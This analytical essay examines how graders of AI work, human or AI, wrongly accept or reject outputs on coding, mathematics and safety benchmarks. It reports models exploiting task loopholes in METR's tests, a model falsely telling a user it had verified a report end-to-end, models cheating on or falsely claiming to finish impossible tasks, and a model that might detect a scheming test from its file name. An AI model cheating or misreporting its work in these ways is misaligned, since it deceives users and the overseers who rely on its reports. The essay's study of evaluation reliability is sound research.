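At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but its tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while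 the tests also covered two other faults that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

The 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If the other 362 tasks are sound and nobody can pass the 82 by working from the description alone, a perfect model would score about 84%. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%, which would allow a perfect model to score 90–95%. A score of 80.9% is therefore close to the most an honest solver could get under OpenAI's figure, but at least 9 points short of it under Epoch AI's.

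A score well above 84% would suggest that the model had guessed requirements missing from the task descriptions or had seen the tasks in training. OpenAI found signs of such training exposure in all the leading models it tested, from three companies. For some tasks, they could reproduce the original fix or the wording of the description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. For one task, the tests required a new parameter missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

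A patch recalled from training may work, so passing it is not a grading error, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model would do on a new problem. The same score can therefore be lowered by tests that reject correct patches and raised by patches the model recalled.

### The replacement

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, in place of SWE-bench Verified. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, confirming 200 as broken. A second review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken.

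Many of the broken tasks had the faults found in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that required details the task never stated. But OpenAI also looked for tests that checked too little and could let an incomplete patch pass. The agents named this as the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The two reviews differed more on this fault than on any other, so the apparent balance between errors that lower scores and errors that raise them depended partly on who did the audit.

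Models can pass broken tasks, so the share of sound tasks is not a ceiling on scores. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Only 531 were sound by the agents' count, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Tests that checked too little can't account for all of these, since they were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the agents' count and 69 by the engineers'. The model must therefore also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests or misleading descriptions, whether by luck, by correctly guessing what the tests required, or from memory.

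### A judge that could not compare fractions

Grading mathematics often requires deciding whether two expressions mean the same thing. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) studied Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. A mathematician checked every problem, repaired those that could be fixed, and set aside 247 that could not be graded with an answer key. Two AI judges then graded five models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems against the key. One was Omni-Judge, which the benchmark's creators had trained to grade answers, and the other was OpenAI's more capable GPT-5 mini.

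| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Difference (points) | Difference on the hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 | −12.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 | −6.7 |

On the hardest problems, the weaker judge scored Gemini 3 Pro, the best model by GPT-5 mini's grades, 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did. This fits the argument that graders underrate models that have overtaken them. But the weaker judge scored the second-best model, Kimi K2 Thinking, almost 4 points higher on the same problems, and GPT-5 more than 2 points higher, so a wider capability gap can't be the whole explanation.

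Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed, which made up about 8% of all its answers. Leaving out cases where the problem or its key was faulty, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them, though its error rate across all answers would be much lower. In most of the sampled cases, it misjudged whether the model's answer and the key were equivalent. On one problem about a cone, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 because the key gave 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number. A judge with this weakness will penalize some models more than others because of how they write their answers.

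GPT-5's total differed little between the two graders because large errors in opposite directions nearly cancelled. The graders disagreed on 338 answers, but the gap of about 1.1 points is a net difference of only 44. Omni-Judge must therefore have rejected about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, and accepted about 147 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If GPT-5 mini's verdicts are correct, Omni-Judge falsely accepted about 23% of GPT-5's wrong answers and falsely rejected about 5% of its right ones. Those rates put the balance point, the accuracy at which the two errors cancel, at 81%, just below GPT-5's score of 84.5%.

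GPT-5 mini was sometimes wrong too. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key listed four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly described an infinite family that includes them. For example, 9 and 2 work because *mn* − 1 is 17 and *m*² + *n*² is 85, which is five times 17. GPT-5 mini had instructions to treat the key as correct, so it rejected this answer. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because the family included the four listed pairs. It did not detect that the key was incomplete.

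The model's answer here was clearly better than the answer key's, but anyone can still check it, since a little arithmetic shows that the key missed a pair. The grader wrongly rejected the answer because it was instructed never to question the key. Ballon and colleagues found wrong or incomplete keys in 11 of the 100 disagreements they sampled, but they did not check the rest of the key systematically.

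Another kind of false rejection appears among the excluded problems, 61 of which had originally come with a picture that was usually missing. For 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it did not have enough information. The grader GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and the grader Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. A weaker model that made up the missing picture and guessed would have had a better chance of matching the answer key.

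### Errors in 42% of the problems

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished math problems that professional mathematicians wrote and checked. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a computer compares that answer with the answer key. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check the flags before any scores changed.

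The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that reviewers corrected 135 problems and removed 12 more. Those 147 problems were 42% of the original 350. Scores were higher across the board, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The old scores were therefore too low. If each of the 147 errors caused the correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect model could have scored no more than 58% on the original version. The real maximum may have been somewhat higher, because a model could sometimes have guessed what the author of a faulty question meant. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest set.

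The errors were there from the start, but at first they made little difference to scores. If they were spread evenly across the problems, a model able to solve 5% of them would have lost about 2 percentage points, and one able to solve 90% would have lost about 38. The underestimate grew because the models improved, as we would expect from the argument. However, a FrontierMath score could hardly have been too high, because the answers are so hard to guess.

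The review also depended on AI models that could find mistakes in mathematicians' work. The human check guarded against mistakes that the AI reviewer shared with the tested models. OpenAI writes of its own audits that flaws in evaluations are easier to detect now because better models can inspect the tasks. The increase in reports of false rejection in 2026 may therefore partly reflect better tools for finding old errors.

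### Eleven hours or 270

Auditors can't correct a score without agreement on what counts as success. METR (2026) had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR detected cheating, such as exploiting a loophole in a task, more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

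R&D World, a trade publication, gives the model's time horizon under three ways of scoring those attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating removed the data for several of the longest tasks, so the middle figure has an uncertainty interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

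Counting a cheated task as a failure is a reasonable judgment of the output, because the model didn't do what the task asked. But it may underestimate the model's ability, since the model might have completed the task honestly without the loophole. Counting it as a success credits the model with an ability it never showed. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three rules. The size of the capability gap doesn't determine whether this score is too high or too low, because so much depends on which rule the assessors choose.

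### Where the auditors looked

Two audits of SWE-bench Verified, published within a few weeks of each other in early 2026, found opposite kinds of grading error. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, and found bad ones. OpenAI examined tasks that its model often failed, and found tests that rejected good patches. Wrongly accepted work can be found only among passes, and wrongly rejected work only among failures, so each audit's sample largely determined which kind of error it could find. Because the audits appeared so close together, they also can't show that the benchmark's errors had shifted from one kind to the other over time.

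The percentages from such audits are also shares of different totals. Let *m* be the score, *x* the share of passes that are wrong, and *y* the share of failures that are right. The bias is then

*mx* − (1 − *m*)*y*

If a model scores 80%, and 60% of its failures are correct programs that the tests rejected, those programs make up 12% of all its outputs. The score is still too high if more than 15% of its passes are wrong, because there are four times as many passes as failures. An audit of only the failures would find a 60% error rate but couldn't show whether the score is too high or too low, because it wouldn't count the incorrect programs that passed.

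For SWE-bench Verified, we don't know enough about how many wrong patches passed or how many correct patches failed to say whether scores are too high or too low. About half of the passing patches were not fit to merge, but an unknown number of those worked. OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but a model can still fail a flawed task because its patch is wrong.

METR also ran a small check for valid work that the tests had rejected, giving the maintainers 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. The maintainers found valid work among the failures on only one task, or 3.7%. METR had not chosen these patches at random, and with so few tasks the true figure could be as high as 19%. Still, 3.7% is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, most likely because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common.

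SWE-bench Pro is a better guide because its auditors looked in the same tasks for both faults that raise scores and faults that lower them. But their filter relied partly on records of how models had failed, so it may have missed tasks that every model passed too easily. Epoch AI announced a review of the whole FrontierMath benchmark, so this kind of selection is unlikely to explain the higher scores. The FrontierMath result is the strongest evidence here that a fixed grader can seriously underrate capable models, although it comes from a format in which nearly all grading errors lower the score.

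If a test can both pass wrong answers and fail correct ones, an auditor would have to sample passes and failures by the same model to learn which error is larger.

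## Do graders who cannot follow the work reject it or defer?

A grader who can't follow a model's work learns little by reading it, so her verdict depends mostly on how often she expected the model to be right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

odds after reading = odds before reading × *L*

The odds are the chance that the output is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. The likelihood ratio, *L*, is the share of right outputs that have the features she noticed divided by the share of wrong outputs that have them. If she expected 30% of outputs to be right, her odds before reading were 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. A feature three times as common in right outputs as in wrong ones raises the odds to about 1.29, or a 56% chance that the output is right.

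When a grader can't tell right work from wrong, *L* is close to 1 and reading the work barely changes her estimate of whether it is right. If graders pass any output they think is more likely right than wrong, a sceptic who expects 30% of outputs to be right rejects everything, and a believer who expects 80% accepts everything.

### When wrong proofs look as good as right ones

A model can put graders in this position just by writing better. Suppose graders can judge a proof only by whether it is polished, and 90% of correct proofs are polished. A weak model polishes 30% of its wrong proofs, and a stronger one polishes 80%. The table gives each grader's estimate of the chance that a proof is correct, assuming both know these percentages.

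| Proof | Sceptic's estimate | Believer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model, polished | 56% | 92% |
| Weak model, unpolished | 6% | 36% |
| Stronger model, polished | 33% | 82% |
| Stronger model, unpolished | 18% | 67% |

With the weak model, the sceptic and the believer both pass the polished proofs and fail the rest, so they accept 30% of wrong proofs and reject 10% of right ones. With the stronger model, the sceptic fails every proof and the believer passes every one. If that model is right half the time, the sceptic's score is 50 points too low and the believer's 50 points too high. A panel of seven sceptics and three believers would give it an average score of 30%, whatever its true success rate.

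A wider capability gap therefore doesn't by itself determine whether graders more often reject correct work or accept incorrect work. False rejection dominates only if graders start out sceptical and stay sceptical as the model improves. A grader who knows the model's record should come to expect more right answers, much as Go players began to study AlphaGo's move 37 after a commentator had taken it for a mistake. But her expectations may lag if nobody tells her which of her verdicts were wrong.

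Grades also depend on how sure an assessor must be before passing work. One who must be 90% sure would fail everything from the stronger model, even if she shared the believer's expectations. A safety policy can set such a threshold through its default rule for doubtful results.

Graders who follow only part of a proof can more easily justify rejecting it than accepting it. Suppose a wrong proof contains one mistake, equally likely to be on any page, and the grader can check a tenth of the pages. If she finds the mistake, she can reject the proof with confidence. Finding nothing is only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely if the proof is correct as if it is wrong. That raises a sceptic's estimate that the proof is correct from 30% to just 32%, so she needs other evidence to accept it.

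In 2026 mathematicians had to decide what to do with a large number of AI proofs, some of which almost nobody could follow.

### Answers to 700 open problems

Thomas Bloom's website tracks 1,179 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tried an AI research agent called Aletheia on the 700 that the site listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia's AI grader, which reads solutions written in ordinary mathematical language, narrowed the answers to 212 that were potentially correct.

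Human mathematicians then went through the 212. Most did not specialize in the fields concerned, and they worked quickly, at some cost in accuracy, to leave a manageable number for the specialists. Setting aside 12 answers that were too ambiguous to mark, the final verdicts were:

| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
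| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The AI grader was almost certainly too generous. It passed 137 flawed answers, so its count of right answers could be too low only if it also rejected more than 137 right ones among the other 488 problems, which the team did not have enough experts to check.

The human experts could follow the work, so they neither rejected it wholesale nor deferred to it. Feng and colleagues write that the right expert could easily have settled any of the questions the agent answered. Only five of the 13 successes seemed to be new solutions by the agent, none of which would have made a research paper by itself. The experts were therefore grading work near or below their own level. The argument predicts false acceptance at that level, and the AI grader's results fit that prediction.

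The slowest step was checking whether an answer addressed the intended problem and whether someone had already published it. The count of new solutions was once nine. On problem 75, the agent correctly solved a non-trivial problem, but outside experts pointed out that it was not the one Erdős had meant. The flaw was in Erdős's own wording, which the website had copied accurately.

AI work on the Erdős problems grew quickly after that. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 problems that a community wiki listed under standalone AI activity as of the end of June. The wiki records very different kinds of activity, so the count can't be treated as 57 correct solutions and compared with DeepMind's 13.

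### A proof that few could follow

In September a much stronger system produced a proof that mathematicians struggled to read. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it can, and that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make its speed grow without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 AI agents reached the proof 88 hours into the project, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean.

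A claimed solution to a famous problem normally deserves skepticism before anyone checks it, but people were expecting a solution to Navier–Stokes. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that everyone agreed it would be the next Millennium Problem to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been getting close to a solution with the help of AI tools.

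Two weeks after the announcement, few mathematicians thought the 166-page proof was wrong. Yet James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, and Buckmaster called it terribly written. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University explained that people believed it anyway because the Lean code compiled, meaning that the computer had accepted every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) had reported the same reason for confidence on the day of the announcement.

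Mathematicians here relied on a machine check instead of rejecting work they couldn't follow or trusting the model's claims about it. Such a check can persuade even a strong sceptic. Suppose she gives a claimed proof a 5% chance of being right. If Lean accepts every right proof and only one wrong proof in 1,000, *L* is 1,000, and Lean's acceptance raises her estimate to about 98%. She can reach that estimate without understanding the proof or considering the model's record.

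Some people still suspended judgement. Within days of the announcement, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it. The article added that scrutiny on this scale often takes at least two years. Most graders can't wait as a prize committee can, because they have to enter a mark.

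### The Lean code and the paper

Lean checks only the code, but readers may assume that it has also checked the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026) showed that the Navier–Stokes code and paper contain different arguments.

The researchers first illustrate the problem with a simple theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write that argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Anyone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

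The same thing can happen whenever compiling is the only test of success. The AI revises its code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. Nothing in that loop checks whether the Lean proof uses the same reasoning as the written one. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to succeed.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate controls *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves something weaker. An estimate of the fluid's pressure also differs from the Lean version in both the bound and the method of proof. GPT-6 Astra pointed out both discrepancies when Bastounis and colleagues asked about them, but confirming them took slow checking by hand.

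They do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported in early November that Hansen thought the code reflected a solution to the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. Mathematicians were still trying to follow the written one.

The machine check therefore supports their verdict if the output is the theorem, but not if it is the 166-page paper. A reader who trusts the paper's intermediate results because the code compiled is deferring to work that nobody has fully checked. Mathematicians who want to build on the paper's methods would need those results to be right.

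Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely hard in principle, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous and no general method can resolve every ambiguity. The task is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. This result covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent people from comparing a particular paper with its code, but an assessor shouldn't expect an automatic translator to be reliable on everything a model might write.

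### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI followed the Navier–Stokes proof in October with 722 mathematics papers. About 45% of them came with some Lean code, and roughly 400 had none. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians' use of Lean, reports that three of those without code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

Three out of about 400 is less than 1%, but that counts only mistakes that somebody found. If most of the papers have had few careful readers, the true error rate could be much higher. A reader can also catch a sign error on one page without following the rest of the paper, but would take much longer to find a gap in the overall strategy.

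The papers with code also need checking. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a false proof through, and an AI rewarded for compiling code may look for ways to satisfy the checker without proving the theorem. Xena argues that Lean code is an important signal, but that people must first run certain tests on the code if an AI wrote it. By 12 November nobody had run these tests systematically for OpenAI's papers.

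For most of the 722, the response so far seems closest to suspended judgement. OpenAI encouraged that response later in October, when its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". But an assessment that counts only verified results would give no credit to a correct paper that nobody had read, which affects the score in the same way as wrongly rejecting it. With hundreds of papers and few qualified readers, this could happen even if every reader were willing to believe the papers.

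### Is it the right theorem?

A proof can be valid at every step without answering the intended question. This was true of 50 of the 63 technically correct answers to Erdős problems. That share probably overstates the usual risk, because misreading a problem often makes it easier to answer correctly. Feng and colleagues still conclude that formal verification could not have solved the problem of misinterpretation. Benchmarks such as Adamczewski and Bloom's FrontierMath Erdős, which use a machine check to determine what counts as solved, rely on formal statements that capture what each problem means.

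OpenAI's next Millennium claim, about Yang–Mills theory, made this the central question. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks mathematicians to prove that it exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of existence only.

OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who withheld it until they could decide whether it was correct, so outsiders could neither accept nor reject it. OpenAI's mathematics advisory group called for the proof's immediate release, according to *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a post by Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University.

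On 3 November the committee's members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with the standard ones. They had not begun by trying to follow all 1,147 pages. A week later they said they were satisfied. They published the code, about a million lines, but Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

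By 25 November the committee had changed its policy and released all the remaining material, including the 1,147 pages, with each item marked as unassessed. In their statement that day, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered had been "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

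This kind of reliance on a machine demands more than accepting code because it compiles. The physicists let Lean check the steps of the proof and used their own expertise to judge what the theorem had to say. Judging that requires much less than understanding why the theorem is true, but it still takes experts. Suppose the machine check makes a grader 98% sure that a formal theorem holds, but she sees a one-in-five chance that it is not the theorem announced. She should be less than 80% sure that the announced result has a proof, and rechecking the same code by machine would barely raise that figure.

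Woit thinks the committee accepted too little. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes a weak form of existence proof unless it comes with further properties, such as a mass gap, and argues that OpenAI's proof is of this kind. Arthur Jaffe, who sits on the committee, wrote that description with Edward Witten. Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", which doesn't imply that it meets the prize's conditions. Lean can't settle the dispute, because both sides could agree that every step is valid.

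The release also led to an exchange in which Woit's reasoning came close to the sceptic's. In the comments on his *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, readers asked about a separate theoretical physics paper, produced largely by a machine. One reader found it clearly written. Woit replied that he had seen thousands of papers make similar claims about quantum gravity without success, and asked why he should spend time on another. He also warned that language models are extremely good at producing work that looks valuable when it isn't.

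Woit's prior on the paper being good is very low, and he treats clear writing as almost no evidence. He may well be right about this paper, but the same reasoning would lead him to dismiss a correct paper that looked like it. In mathematics, however, he accepts a Lean-verified proof of something new and important as showing that a paper contains something worthwhile. The same grader can therefore reject one long AI manuscript unread and take another seriously, depending on whether a machine has checked it.

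### Work that no computer can check

Mathematics is probably a poor guide to how experts would grade a treatment plan or a research proposal. A theorem has a precise statement, and a computer can check whether a proof establishes it. No program can confirm from the text alone that a drug will work or that an experiment will succeed, so the grader has to rely on her own judgement, what she knows about the model, or somebody trying the idea out.

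Formal proof has limits even within mathematics. Feng and colleagues note that mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into Lean, which restricts what a model can build on. Formalization can also be slow. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof took much longer to formalize than to write. According to a press release quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the models produced the written proof on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. For those five weeks, a grader would have had only the written argument.

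The famous cases also received unusual attention. Five senior physicists spent weeks on one result. An assessor who has to mark several hundred outputs can't convene a committee for each, and a form with only "pass" and "fail" gives her no way to record that she doesn't know. Her suspended judgement is then recorded as a rejection if the rules require her to fail anything unverified, or as an acceptance if they require her to pass anything without an obvious fault.

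Mathematics therefore provides little evidence that experts reject correct work because the model is far ahead of them. But this isn't very reassuring, because the machine check was there to prevent such rejections.

### When experts follow bad advice

Experts sometimes defer to a machine even when they could have judged the case themselves. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to about 20% for the least experienced, 25% for the moderately experienced and 46% for the most experienced.

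The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, as a good record would for any grader. Experience only partly protected them from following wrong suggestions. The experiment shows that people can defer without a wide capability gap. It doesn't measure false acceptance exactly, because the radiologists were making their own classifications with a suggestion in view, and the supposed AI was not more capable than they were. Still, if people follow wrong advice on images they know how to read, they may be at least as likely to follow it on work they can't evaluate.

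A model can also argue for its answer. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuading someone to donate is different from persuading an expert that a proof is sound, so these results don't give an error rate for graders.

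Persuasion could reduce false rejection if it helped a sceptical grader see why an unfamiliar answer was right. But a grader who can't check the answer should give weight to an argument only if right answers are easier to argue for than wrong ones. If the model argues equally well for both, *L* is 1 and the argument should not change her estimate. People don't always discount arguments in this way. Wen and colleagues' graders accepted many more wrong answers after training made the model's arguments more consistent but its answers no more accurate. If a stronger model has the same effect on experts, it will persuade sceptical graders to accept wrong answers, and its scores will be too high.

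## Does the shift lead safety assessments from false alarm to false reassurance?

An inflated score makes a model look more dangerous only if the test measures a dangerous ability. In a propensity assessment, a high score means the model seems honest and careful, so a grader who passes flawed work makes the model look safer than it is. So does a reviewer who passes a flawed study that calls the model safe.

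The table gives a harmless example of each case, with battery design standing in for an ability that assessors would worry about.

| What people are judging | Flawed work accepted | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | False alarm: the grader passes a battery design that would never hold a charge | False reassurance: the grader fails a design that would work, because it looks like no battery she knows |
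| What a model tends to do | False reassurance: the model leaves a month of receipts out of a club's accounts, and the grader passes them as complete | False alarm: the accounts are complete, but the grader takes an odd layout for an attempt to hide something |
| Research on whether a system is safe | False reassurance: a reviewer accepts a study that tested a spam filter only on the emails used to build it | False alarm: a reviewer rejects a sound study of the filter because he can't follow its statistics |

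The bottom row applies when the study's conclusion is reassuring. If the study finds a fault in the filter, the two entries swap, because a reviewer who wrongly rejects that finding leaves people trusting a faulty filter.

If graders move from accepting flawed work to rejecting good work as models pull ahead, the argument is right about capability assessments, which would drift from false alarm to false reassurance. But propensity assessments would drift the other way. *Variation in Verification* found that AI graders missed more of the mistakes stronger models made, but did not reject more of those models' right answers. If the same holds for flaws that a model hides, false reassurance about its honesty will keep growing as the gap widens, instead of giving way to false alarm.

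### One missed flaw, two wrong conclusions

A single false acceptance can distort both kinds of assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes a search by Claude for problems in 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished version by Anthropic's staff. Claude found 16 cases in which the model had reported work as done or verified when it wasn't.

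In one case, a user asked the model to rebuild a revenue report. The model ran several checks on the code but never ran the report itself, then told the user it had verified the change "end-to-end". The user ran the report and it failed immediately.

Anthropic cites cases like this as evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers. A grader who had missed the flaw would have overrated the model's skill, which would have exaggerated the danger, and also its honesty, which would have hidden some of the danger.

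The direction of the error also depends on what assessors do after grading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts contain a hidden flaw, and a grader catches 4 of them but wrongly flags 49 of the 980 clean transcripts. Her count of 53 is far above the true 20, which is a false alarm. But if a colleague then reads the 53 flagged transcripts and clears the 49 clean ones, the final report lists only 4, which is false reassurance. Nobody rechecks the 947 transcripts she passed, so the report omits the 16 flaws she missed.

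The same habit would lower the result of a capability assessment. The alarming outputs in that case are the successes, so a colleague who rechecks only those will remove false acceptances and leave every false rejection in place. Checking only the alarming results therefore pushes both kinds of assessment towards false reassurance, whatever the size of the capability gap.

### Safety research that nobody can check

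Some AI developers hope to use AI agents for alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Each generation of agents would help establish whether the next one is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce convincing safety assessments that are badly wrong, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

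Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They then judge how much they can infer from the results about the model they care about. That judgement has no clear criteria, and Bowkis and colleagues think people make it in systematically flawed ways. They argue that agents that learn from such judgements will repeat the flaws, and that a human reviewer is unlikely to notice them.

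Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more errors in the work of AI agents than in human research. Training on approval removes the mistakes that people can see, as it did in the study by Wen and colleagues. Agents may also make mistakes that would never occur to a person, such as saving a test for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal) in a file called `scheming_test.py`. A model that saw the file name would know it was being tested and could behave well for that reason. A reviewer who checked only the method and the statistics would pass the study, even though its reassuring result would be worthless.

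In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct a mistake, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

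Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect undetected errors but don't measure how often reviewers would miss them. They cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of its attempts and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. Somebody caught these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many are still fairly easy to catch. They warn about harder tasks, where a false claim of success would be more difficult to disprove.

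An assessment can also be falsely reassuring even if reviewers judge each study correctly. Suppose ten studies test whether a model is safe. Each has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. An assessor who started at even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 1 in 59,000.

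Now suppose all ten studies rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, they will all give reassuring results whether or not the model is safe. Given that risk, ten reassuring results are only about four times as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one, and the chance of danger is about 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents with the same training to share more of their assumptions than human researchers do. They also expect the links between studies to be harder to find when agents produce many more of them.

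A strict reviewer could avoid unwarranted confidence by rejecting every study he couldn't fully check. He would also reject sound research, which might leave the developer with no accepted evidence that a safe model was safe. That would be a false alarm, or at least a delay. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish their worry from a failure to find any solution, which people would at least know about.

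### Thresholds that depend on novelty

In capability assessments, wrongly rejecting a model's work should matter most when a danger threshold requires something that no expert has done. *AI and biological risk*, a post that forecasts when models will reach such thresholds, compares the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2025. Both frameworks had a lower level for models that could substantially help novices obtain dangerous weapons, and an upper level for models that could help experts develop new kinds of weapons.

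Anthropic's 2026 system cards keep a similar distinction. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can stand in for the rare specialists whose expertise is the main barrier to developing new kinds. Graders can check CB-1 work against what experts already know, but they may have nothing to compare CB-2 work with.

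Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but concluded that it fell short of CB-2, while admitting that the second conclusion was far less clear than for earlier models. Most of the evidence came from human judgement. Experts questioned the model and scored how much it helped, and outside specialists graded plans that teams had written with it.

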